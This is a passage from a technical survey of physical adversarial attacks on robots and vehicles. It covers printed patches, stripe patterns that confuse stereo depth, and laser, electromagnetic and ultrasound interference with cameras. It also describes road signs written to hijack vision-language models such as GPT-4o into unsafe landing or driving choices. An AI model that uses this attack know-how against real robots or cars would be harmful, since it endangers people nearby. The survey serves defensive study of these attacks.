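Liu, Ruan and colleagues also saw all three kinds of change cause failures on a real robot arm, though the paper's main text gives no failure rates for those trials. *Eva-VLA* shows how much harm bad light can do by itself. They never combined it with a patch, so the paper leaves open whether bad light makes an attack stronger or weaker.

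### Separating bad light from an attack

Bad light can weaken a pattern and also make the robot fail unaided. The two effects push the failure rate in opposite directions, so a failure rate measured under attack in bad light can't show how well the attack worked. These invented success rates illustrate the problem:

| | Normal light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 90% | 50% |
| With the patch | 30% | 25% |

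Dim light reduces the patch's effect on the robot's failure rate from 60 percentage points to 25. With the patch, the robot fails in 70% of runs in normal light and 75% in dim light. Without it, the robot fails in 10% of runs in normal light and 50% in dim light. Comparing only the runs with the patch would therefore make the attack look stronger in dim light, when it is actually weaker.

Yang and colleagues' test of a patterned sphere shows how large the error can be. RDT succeeded in 60% of runs on the clear table without the sphere, but in only 2% of runs in the varied scenes with it. Comparing these figures would attribute a 58-point drop to the sphere, whereas comparing runs with and without the sphere in the varied scenes gives a drop of 31 points. Even the correct comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lighting, because the materials and clutter changed too.

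The team allowed for contrast changes of up to 20% when computing the sphere's texture, but the shadow in the worked example cuts contrast by nearly half.

Very little evidence isolates the effect of lighting on attacks against real robots. Liu and colleagues turned off the random changes in brightness and contrast when they tested their tabletop patch in simulation. Their printed patches disrupted a real robot, which shows that the pattern still worked with at least one printer and in at least one room. The bottle trial by Wang and colleagues supports the same limited conclusion. Lee and colleagues tested a patterned object under different real lighting conditions, and they describe the attack as effective under various environmental conditions.

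The adversarial stop signs from 2018 generally fooled detectors less often outdoors than indoors, but the surroundings changed along with the light, so lighting alone may not explain the difference.

Attack detectors also have to distinguish attacks from ordinary lighting changes, or they will raise false alarms when someone opens the blinds. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) checks whether the robot's position in the image agrees with its joint measurements. In simulation, the method still located the robot correctly when the lighting or background changed, but patches made its estimate inaccurate. In the paper's real-world trial, which used a toy duck and a bowl, the undefended robot succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without a patch and 5 of 20 with one.

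## Written signs, striped patterns and light aimed at the camera

A computed patch or texture works because its colours are chosen to affect a particular model, so anything that alters those colours or shifts them in the image can weaken it. Other attacks don't depend on such a close fit. A written sign has to be readable, repeated stripes cause errors in the distance measured by a pair of cameras, and a strong light can ruin the picture for any model. These attacks avoid some of the limits on patches but have others.

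### Signs that a robot takes as instructions

Some robots choose their next action with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model would follow a sign placed in the robot's view. Most of the signs carried a command or a claim about the scene, whereas the sticker in Iranmanesh and Liu's household test carried only an object's name.

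A readable sign can remain effective after changes that spoil a computed pattern. Letters are recognisable in many sizes, colours and fonts, and vision-language models learn from pictures that include this variety. Turning a sign 60° away from the camera makes its letters look half as wide, but they usually remain readable. Dark letters still stand out from a pale background when a shadow removes nearly half of a print's contrast, and a printer's colour errors hardly matter for black ink.

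Distance still limits whether a robot can read a sign. By the pixel formula, a letter 5 cm tall is about 23 pixels tall at 1 m from the example camera and 8 pixels at 3 m. If the robot shrinks its pictures to 224 pixels, those heights fall to about 8 and 3 pixels, and 3 pixels are too few to tell most letters apart. A model that works on larger pictures can read the same sign from further away, so upgrading the robot's vision may help the attacker.

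#### Three simulated tasks

Burbano and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5, both from 2024, on three tasks. In the first, a drone must make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign is on the crowded one. In the second, the driving system DriveLM uses six camera images to choose a car's next action. In the third, a drone running CloudTrack looks for a police car, and the attacker puts text on an ordinary car.

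The team pasted the signs into drone pictures from a simulator and driving pictures from real streets. An attack counted as a success if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The paper's headline success rates are 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 95.5% for tracking, but its detailed results for tracking are 92.0% and 92.5%.

The table compares new pictures with those the team used to design each sign. The "no sign" column shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer to the new pictures when they contained no sign.

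| Task | Model | No sign | Sign, design pictures | Sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

With GPT-4o, the signs worked about as well in new pictures as in the old ones. InternVL was harder to steer. In the driving task, it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without any sign, and the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If that is right, a model can be less vulnerable to these signs because it reads text poorly.

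The team also computed an ordinary adversarial patch for the landing task. It raised the rate of wrong choices from 0% to 10% when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and to 40% when it covered 64%. These results can't be compared directly with those for the signs because the patch targeted a third model, LLaVA. The patch also had to produce one particular wrong answer in many different pictures, which is harder than making a robot arm fail in any way.

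#### Readable signs that failed

A readable sign doesn't always change what the model does. In one example, GPT-4o correctly kept a car stopped for crossing pedestrians even though someone held up a sign telling it to go on. It also ignored a second sign with a different command, until researchers changed the sign's colours but not its wording. This single pair of images is weak evidence about colour, since these models can answer the same question differently on another try.

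A larger test measured the effects of wording and colour separately. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with tuned colours but less suitable words succeeded 6.3% of the time. Signs with better words in plain colours, such as black and white, succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the full method reached 72.8%. In the tracking task, the corresponding figures were 0%, 86.5% and 92%.

The choice of words evidently matters most. The landing result suggests that colour can matter a lot too, even though plain black letters on white are about as legible as text can be. However, the team tested every shortlisted phrase in plain colours, while the full method could pick the best one, so some of the gap probably comes from the choice of phrase.

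Like patches, signs designed for one view work less well in others. In the landing task, signs that Burbano and colleagues designed for a single scene succeeded 84.4% of the time in that scene but 48.4% in new ones, compared with 72.8% and 71.4% for a sign designed for several scenes. Legibility alone can't explain this drop, because the words were presumably still readable in the new scenes.

#### What the view, weather and lighting tests covered

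The team took the drone pictures from random positions around a simulated flight path and varied the camera's tilt. They describe a wide range of angles, altitudes and distances but don't break down the success rates by any of them, so we can't tell at what distance or angle the signs stopped working.

In a separate test, the team attached a sign to a roof in a flight simulator, so the drone saw it in perspective and in changing light as it approached. The drone chose the safer roof in every run without the sign, but flew to the hazardous one in 92% of runs with it. This is better evidence than the pasted signs, but every run replayed the same flight path, so the test covered only the views along one approach.

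The weather test used a filter to add rain to the finished pictures. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate stayed at about 72% for landing and fell from 91% to 80% for tracking. With InternVL, it rose by about 10 points in both tasks. The paper doesn't report how often InternVL gave the wrong answer in rain without a sign, so the rain alone may have caused the rise by making its answers worse. The test didn't include driving, and a filter can't show how water affects a paper sign.

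#### A printed sign and a small robotic car

Burbano and colleagues then printed signs on paper and tested them with a small robotic car while a second car blocked its way. The right command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to drive on. The team varied the lighting and the positions of the sign and the second car.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other car | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
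| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

The paper's headline success rate of at least 87% applies only to GPT-4o. Its definition of success includes a collision, but the evaluation used photographs taken from the car's position, so the rates probably count wrong commands rather than crashes. The paper shows one success in poor light and one in better light but gives no separate rates for the two conditions. It also reports no trial with a blank sign or one with irrelevant words, though badly chosen words did poorly in simulation, so it is unlikely that just any sign would work.

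In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the other car and the risk of a collision, but still cited the sign as a reason to move forward. The model had described the scene correctly, so a sharper camera or better viewing angle would not have prevented the mistake.

The attack works only if the robot uses a model that reads text and lets that text affect its decisions, and many robots don't. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand. People nearby can read the sign too, but they may not understand it if it is in another language. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed DriveLM's answers.

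Removing all text from the robot's pictures would stop these attacks, but a car has to read road signs and a delivery robot has to read door numbers. Burbano and colleagues argue that a robot should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation.

### Repeated stripes and two-camera depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures distance from the shift between them. Near objects shift more than far ones:

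distance = focal length in pixels × gap between the cameras ÷ shift in pixels

With two of the example cameras 30 cm apart, a surface 7 m away shifts by 466 × 0.3 ÷ 7, or about 20 pixels.

To find this shift, the software takes a point in the left picture and looks along the same row of the right picture for the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025), a study of attacks on this process, writes the search as

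d*(x) = the value of d that minimises C(x, d)

Here C measures how badly the point x in the left picture matches the point x − d in the right one. If the surface carries a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

Several shifts therefore fit about equally well. If the pattern in the example repeats every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels match about as well as the correct shift of 20. The software may then place the surface at 9.3 m or 5.6 m instead of 7 m.

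This ambiguity doesn't depend on exact colours. As the robot moves closer, the true shift between the two pictures and the spacing of the stripes grow in proportion, so the false matches remain. Tilting the pattern changes the spacing, but the stripes still repeat, and dimmer light affects both pictures alike. However, the stripes have to be wide enough for the cameras to resolve.

#### The University of Florida's tests

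The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study that Sara Rampazzi led with two universities in Japan. The researchers found the same weakness in all the sensors, conventional matching programs and AI models they tested, so an attacker may not need to tailor the pattern to a particular model.

In a driving test, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team worked in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at a test track.

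The university's announcement supports the claim that the weakness is widespread, but it doesn't name the systems, give the sizes of the errors, or show how close to the cameras and how directly in front of them the pattern has to be. Rampazzi also points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. A robot's maker therefore has a reason to fix the problem even if nobody attacks the robot.

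The team's fix for conventional programs recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong match. For AI systems, the team changed the models instead of training them on more examples of stripes.

#### When repetition isn't enough

According to the university, a small pattern in the right place can be enough for an attack. *DepthVanish* found that simply repeating a pattern on a small patch had very little effect. When the patch was 7 m away, the model's estimate was 7.1 m. Earlier attacks had spread the repeating pattern over the whole image. A patch has edges and surroundings that don't repeat, and a model can probably use those to pick the right match.

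*DepthVanish* got much larger errors after changing the layout of the repeats. The two findings are therefore compatible, but they show that not every striped surface will confuse every stereo system. The attacker still has to design the layout, though this takes much less work than designing a pattern to match a model's internal calculations.

In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested two patches over a range of distances, one with a structured pattern and one with colours computed pixel by pixel. They drove a ground vehicle towards the patches and stopped 2 m away. The cameras were 1.8 m above the ground and 30 cm apart, and each test produced about 144 pairs of pictures. The team had no laser scanner to measure the true distances, so they also estimated these from stereo pictures, which makes the size of the errors less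 certain.

A computed texture can also fool stereo cameras, but the pattern has to be consistent between the two views. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested a vehicle covered in a computed texture and found that the texture had little effect without this consistency. Regular stripes meet the condition without calculation because they look much the same from two positions a few centimetres apart.

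The main limit on stripe attacks is the robot's design. They matter for a drone or car that avoids obstacles using stereo depth, which measures distance by matching two pictures. Most of the robot arms in the earlier experiments feed ordinary colour pictures straight into a model without this matching, so the ambiguity described here doesn't arise.

### Interference with the camera itself

An attacker can also disturb the camera instead of changing what is in front of it. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of camera interference on four VLAs. A laser can overwhelm the sensor or add coloured stripes to the picture, and a projector can add a false image. Electromagnetic interference can discolour strips of the picture or join parts of different frames. Ultrasound can disturb the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, so that the camera corrects for movement that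 never happened and blurs the picture.

All six attacks work without a computed pattern, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Only the lasers and the projector use light, which the attacker can switch on and off, unlike a print.

Lu and colleagues recorded or modelled each effect and added it to simulator pictures at three strengths. They then used real equipment against a Franka arm with one camera facing the table and another on the gripper. Each percentage in the results table is the simulated success rate at the highest strength, averaged over four groups of tasks. The second figure is the number of successes in ten real runs of a block-moving task.

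| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | Pi0 | Pi0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% / 5 | 97% / 8 | 94% / 10 | 86% / 10 |
| Laser, blinding | 0% / 0 | 48% / 0 | 53% / 0 | 61% / 0 |
| Laser, stripes | 6% / 0 | 83% / 0 | 76% / 3 | 78% / 0 |
| Projected image | 39% / 0 | 93% / 1 | 91% / 1 | 84% / 0 |
| Electromagnetic, strips | 46% / 0 | 96% / 0 | 93% / 6 | 84% / 0 |
| Electromagnetic, joined frames | 2% / 0 | 66% / 0 | 76% / 0 | 76% / 0 |
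| Ultrasound blur | 0% / 0 | 45% / 0 | 61% / 1 | 68% / 0 |

In 19 of the 24 combinations of interference and model, the real arm failed all ten runs. In these serious but untargeted failures, the arm dropped objects, grasped the wrong ones, collided with things or moved erratically.

In simulation, a projected image barely affected any of the three models that use more than one camera, but they completed only 2 of 30 real runs between them. For these models, the paper's table doesn't support the "strong alignment" it describes between simulated and real results. The simulation badly underestimated the harm, whereas many simulated patch tests overstate it.

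One possible reason is that the real interference was stronger than the simulated version or reached both cameras. The models may also have been easier to disrupt on the real arm, where the team had trained them on only an hour of demonstrations. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. With ten runs per condition, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

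Training on disturbed images helped in simulation. Medium-strength ultrasound blur had left OpenVLA with almost no successes. Retraining raised its average success rate to 44% but lowered its success rate without interference by about 3 points. The retraining used the same six kinds of interference as the test, although Lu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to unfamiliar disturbances. They report no real-arm results for the retrained models.

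#### Line of sight and aim

Interference depends less on viewing angle and colour accuracy than a patch does, but the main difficulty is getting enough of the signal to the camera. A blinding laser needs a clear path to the lens, and a projector needs a clear path to either the lens or a surface the camera can see. Ultrasound and electromagnetic interference don't need a clear path, but both weaken with distance.

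Lu and colleagues varied the laser's strength but not its distance or aim. Strength falls when a beam is off target or comes from further away. In simulation, Pi0 succeeded in 93% of runs with a weak blinding laser, 92% with a medium one and 53% with a strong one. If real cameras behave similarly, a poorly aimed beam may have almost no effect, but the gap between the simulated and real results makes that a risky assumption.

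A moving camera is particularly hard to keep in a beam. A wrist camera that moves sideways at half a metre per second crosses a beam 5 cm wide in a tenth of a second. Widening the beam to 50 cm would keep the camera inside it for a second, but would spread the same light over a hundred times the area. With a fixed camera above a table, the attacker doesn't have this problem, but still has to put equipment where its light can reach the lens.

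Producing a particular false distance takes more precise aim than blinding a camera. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) used two light sources to make a stereo camera register patches of glare as an object at the wrong distance. In one outdoor example, projectors 9 m away produced a false object close to the camera. *DoubleStar* acknowledges that the method works only within certain limits on the distance and angle between the lights and the cameras. A drone in flight keeps changing both.

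Attackers can also combine light with a printed patch. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that is activated by a long-distance laser, so that it affects chosen vehicles instead of every one that passes. The attacker can control the timing, but the patch must be in the camera's view and the laser must reach its target.

An attacker who scratches a camera's lens doesn't need to aim a light at it. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch turned bright light into a streak across the picture, which changed the vision system's distance measurements. The researchers scratched only one lens of a commercial stereo camera, and it measured a surface 21 m away as being about 2 m away. The clean second lens didn't help because a stereo system needs both pictures to measure depth. In the tablecloth experiments, by contrast, one clean view often let Pi0.5 recover. However,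 the attacker has to reach the lens first, and an operator who inspects the cameras may find the scratch.

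## From a misread image to a failed task

A vision model's mistake does no harm until it changes what the robot does. In many cars and drones, software between the model and the motors can discard an error that lasts only a few frames. Many robot arms have less of this software. The effect of an attack therefore depends on when its errors occur and how long they last, and a success rate averaged over frames shows neither.

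### How software absorbs an error

A detector works on one image at a time. In most self-driving systems, a second program called a tracker links detections of the same object across frames, estimates its speed and predicts where it will be next. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe two thresholds that make a tracker tolerant of detection mistakes. With commonly recommended settings and 30 frames a second, the tracker starts to follow an object only after 6 frames of steady detection and drops it only after 60 frames without a detection.

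To erase an object the car is already tracking, an attacker would then have to hide it for two seconds without a break, or 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that this takes a per-frame success rate above 98%, because fooling 59 of the 60 frames is not enough. The figure is only a rough guide. If the frames were independent, a 98.3% success rate would fool all 60 in 36% of attempts. An attack that worked in every frame for two seconds and then never again would succeed with a much lower average success rate.

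Smoothing has a similar effect on movements. Suppose a controller sets each steering command to 80% of the previous command plus 20% of the model's new one. If the model's command is wrong by 30° in a single frame, the steering command shifts by 6°, and the error fades over the following frames. If the model repeats the mistake for ten frames, the error grows to about 27°. The majority vote that Lu, Sibai and colleagues proposed in 2017 is also vulnerable to repeated mistakes.

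Data from other sensors can also override the camera's. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in a simulator with patches placed in the scene. Two of the programs ignore the vision model's steering if it points too far from the next GPS waypoint, and head for the waypoint instead. Patches meant to stop the car often worked across programs. Some patches meant to steer it misled the model without turning the car, because they also had to get past the GPS rule and the steering controller.

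A tracker can also make a short error last longer. In a second attack, Jia and colleagues erased the true detection of a vehicle and added a false one slightly to the side. The tracker registered the shift as movement and gave the vehicle a false speed. When the detections returned to normal, the vehicle was no longer where the tracker predicted it would be, so the false track could last for up to two seconds while the real vehicle went untracked for a fifth of a second. On 20 street videos, the attack needed only two or three altered frames on average. The team edited the videos digitally and computed the patch for particular frames. A printed patch would be much harder to make because it would have to produce the right shift at the right moment.

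### Published attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. The group, which is separate from the two Wang teams that attacked robot arms, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They label the cars C1 to C4 without identifying them. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both.

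The team reproduced three attacks that hide signs: one by Eykholt and colleagues, one by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method called FTE, which had reportedly fooled one unnamed commercial car. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern against two public detectors and relied on it working on the cars too. They drove past each printed sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park in sunny weather. A run counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. The table shows the number of successful runs.

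| Attack | Computed against | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
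| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

The team tried 30 combinations, counting each speed-limit car separately, and 2 worked, a success rate of 6.7%. Both were old attacks on stop signs that worked reliably against one popular car. The other 28 combinations had no effect. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors that the attackers had not computed the pattern for.

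The slow speed probably made the attacker's job harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had about six times as many chances to detect each sign as they would at 30 mph. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands.

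#### Spatial memorization

The team also found that three of the cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present in every run, but C1 never did. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The car stores a detected sign and its position until it has passed that position, however long that takes. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most.

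They suggest that this memory may be a major reason most of the attacks failed, but the road tests offer little support for that. All six attacks failed on C1, which has no such memory, and the two that worked did so on C2, which has it. A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns had little effect on the cars' own detectors.

### Hiding a sign and faking one

Memory does change what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign from a car that stores it, the attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A false sign may need to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

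chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 90% of the time at each of 20 moments hides the sign at all 20 moments in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of passes. A false sign that works only 10% of the time at each moment appears at least once in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of passes.

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning but let the success rate vary with distance. They divide the approach into n bands and calculate

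chance of hiding = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d ÷ nvt)

where f is the share of frames in which the attack works in each band, d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed, and t is the shortest sighting that the car will store. The table compares this result with the usual per-frame average for printed stop signs, each tested on the detector it was designed to fool.

| Attack | Frames fooled, average | Frames fooled, weakest 5 m band | Calculated chance of hiding the sign |
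|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The last column depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test shows that one second is enough, but a much shorter sighting might be too. The team therefore averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second to get the 45.1%, but the result varies widely across that range. For the attack by Zhao and colleagues at 30 mph, the formula gives a 70% chance of hiding the sign if the car needs 1 second to store it, and less than 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds.

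The calculation also reverses the ranking of two attacks by Zhao and colleagues. Per frame, their method hid a real sign about three times as often as it produced a false one. With memory included, the false sign has an 87.6% chance of appearing, almost twice the hiding attack's 45.1% chance of success. In a reproduction based on Eykholt and colleagues' attack, Zhao and colleagues' design for making false signs work at more distances raised the per-frame rate from under 70% to over 80%, but the calculated chance of the sign appearing rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

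#### False signs on the road

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested false signs on two commercial cars. They used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or graffiti but that a detector identifies as a traffic sign. They drove each car past a poster ten times per set-up and cleared its memory between runs. The car's display showed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of runs.

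This high rate fits the prediction that false signs are easier, but it doesn't prove that memory is the reason. The posters also fooled detectors in 83.3% of individual frames in outdoor tests, so they would probably have succeeded on a car without memory too.

A car may show a false sign on its display and still not stop. In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues found that a car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for false signs made with three earlier designs. They attribute this mainly to range, since the detector recognised the older signs only from close up, with little time left to react. A single detection can be enough to trigger a warning light, but braking requires an early detection and, in a system with a tracker, usually several in a row.

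### When frames succeed or fail together

Real frames are not independent. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, treats errors caused by rain as independent, but not errors caused by a reflective car, because the same surface keeps causing them. A printed attack resembles the reflective car because the print, the sun and the camera's settings hardly change during one pass. If the attack works in one frame, it is therefore more likely to work in the next.

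The attack's strength also varies with distance, which has the opposite effect on the calculation. The table shows four ways 20 moments could produce the same average success rates as before.

| How the 20 moments behave | Real sign stays hidden (90% average) | False sign appears (10% average) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four groups of five, each succeeding or failing together | 66% | 34% |
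| All 20 succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |
| Result depends only on distance | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the hiding attack works at 18 distances and always fails at the other two, so the car sees the sign on every pass. The false sign works at two distances and fails at the rest, so the car sees it on every pass too. Shared conditions therefore help an attacker who hides signs and hinder one who fakes them, while variation in the attack's strength over distance does the reverse. Depending on which effect is stronger, the 12% and 88% can change to almost any value. The formula used by Wang and colleagues accounts for variation over distance but not for shared conditions, so it may underestimate hiding attacks and overestimate false signs.

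Errors can cluster strongly in simulated driving tests. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put patches on a bus shelter and a billboard and checked three driving models every half second. The patches produced the attacker's chosen action in 73.5–76.0% of frames, in unbroken runs of 6.2 to 7.8 frames. If the frames were independent, even the longest run in a ten-frame approach would average about five. Distance to the patch and conditions shared by the frames may both have contributed.

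Long runs of missed detections matter more than the average detection rate. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, made a simulated car fail to detect the vehicle ahead for gaps of varying length. Above a detection rate of about 75%, more detections didn't prevent more collisions. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

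Short, frequent errors can still be dangerous when a car has to track movement. In another test, the car detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but kept failing to match the detections from one frame to the next. As the chance of a failed match approached 50%, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake.

### Whether fooled detectors cause driving violations

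Five of the six researchers behind the commercial test had earlier asked whether attacks on detectors make a car break traffic rules. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often four detectors missed them in each distance band. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a route planner and brakes, and deleted its stop-sign detections at those rates.

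The earlier attacks never made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although they caused missed detections in about 45% of frames on average. The signs were hard to detect from far away but easier closer up, and the car was still tracking the sign when it needed to brake. With one attack by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15–20 m, just before the 15 m stopping distance for 30 mph.

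The per-frame averages also overstated the attacks' effect. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had an average success rate of 71.2% against YOLO v2, but in five of the nine distance bands averaged, the sign was too far away for the detector to find even when unaltered. In the four nearest bands, the detector missed the altered sign in only 35% of frames.

The team then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking. They also accounted for how small a sign looks during most of a car's approach, whereas earlier methods weighted every size equally. The table shows how often the simulated car ran the sign, with each figure based on ten runs. It leaves out speeds at which the car also ran an unaltered sign.

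| Detector | Attack | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Eykholt and colleagues | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 72%. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because of what the attackers had aimed for, and their failure offers little assurance against someone who designs an attack for the whole car.

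The zeros also depend on hard braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop from 35 mph, but one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m, so it has to detect the sign sooner. With the gentler braking, the original FTE attack made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

The zeros do not extend to other objects. An older patterned T-shirt, designed to hide its wearer from a detector, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. The study gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in a plain shirt, so some of those crashes might have happened anyway.

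The simulation probably also underestimated the hiding attacks, because it deleted detections at random, frame by frame. Suppose a tracker drops a sign after six missed frames, as one of the tested settings does, and the detector misses 60% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is about 5%. If they come in long stretches, that chance could approach 60%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on real cars remains unclear.

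### Robot arms without a memory

Robot arms that run a VLA lack many of these protections. *ActMem* (2026) notes that most VLAs choose their actions from the current observation alone, and *ActMem-VLA* (2026) adds that such a model can repeat or skip steps when two stages of a task look alike. These models have no tracker to keep a bottle's position through a bad frame, so a misread image can change the arm's next movement.

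However, a model without memory also can't store a mistake. Han and colleagues' arm resumed its task when they removed the printed patch, whereas the household robot tested by Iranmanesh and Liu kept a wrong label in its map. Adding memory could therefore help or harm, and memory alone may not help much. In tests without attacks in *HELM* (2026), letting OpenVLA use 32 steps of history raised its success on long tasks by 5.4 percentage points. A system that also checked actions in advance and could undo failed steps raised it by 23.1 points, from 58.4% to 81.5%.

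An arm's main protection is the closed loop, in which each new picture shows the result of the last movement. A simple model of how an error develops is

next error = a × current error + any new mistake

Over 50 steps, a 1 mm error shrinks to almost nothing if a is 0.9 but grows to 117 mm if a is 1.1. A robot that learned by copying demonstrations risks this growth because an error can take it into positions the demonstrations never covered, where its next action is likely to be worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in control problems that look easy.

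*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking as a way to limit growing errors. The model outputs several actions at once, and the robot carries them all out before using a new picture. During an attack, however, one misread picture can then determine the arm's movements for longer. With OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs eight actions at a time, at 20 a second, this lasts 0.4 seconds.

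#### Removing the patch during a task

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well a simulated arm recovers after a patch is removed. They pasted a patch over 5% of both camera images and waited until it had clearly begun to change OpenVLA-OFT's actions. They removed the patch zero, one, two or five action chunks later and let the robot finish in the time left.

The experiment compared the attack with three controls to test whether it did more than push the arm off course. One control was a patch of random colours. The other two added errors as large as the attack's directly to the robot's actions, one in a new random direction each time and the other in a fixed direction. The table shows how often the robot completed its task after the disturbance ended.

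| Tasks | Further chunks before removal | Computed patch | Random patch | Random-direction errors | Fixed-direction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| Long | 1 | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Long | 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Long | 5 | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |
| Goal | 0 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Goal | 1 | 93.5% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 96.7% |
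| Goal | 2 | 75.0% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.4% |
| Goal | 5 | 39.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 85.4% |

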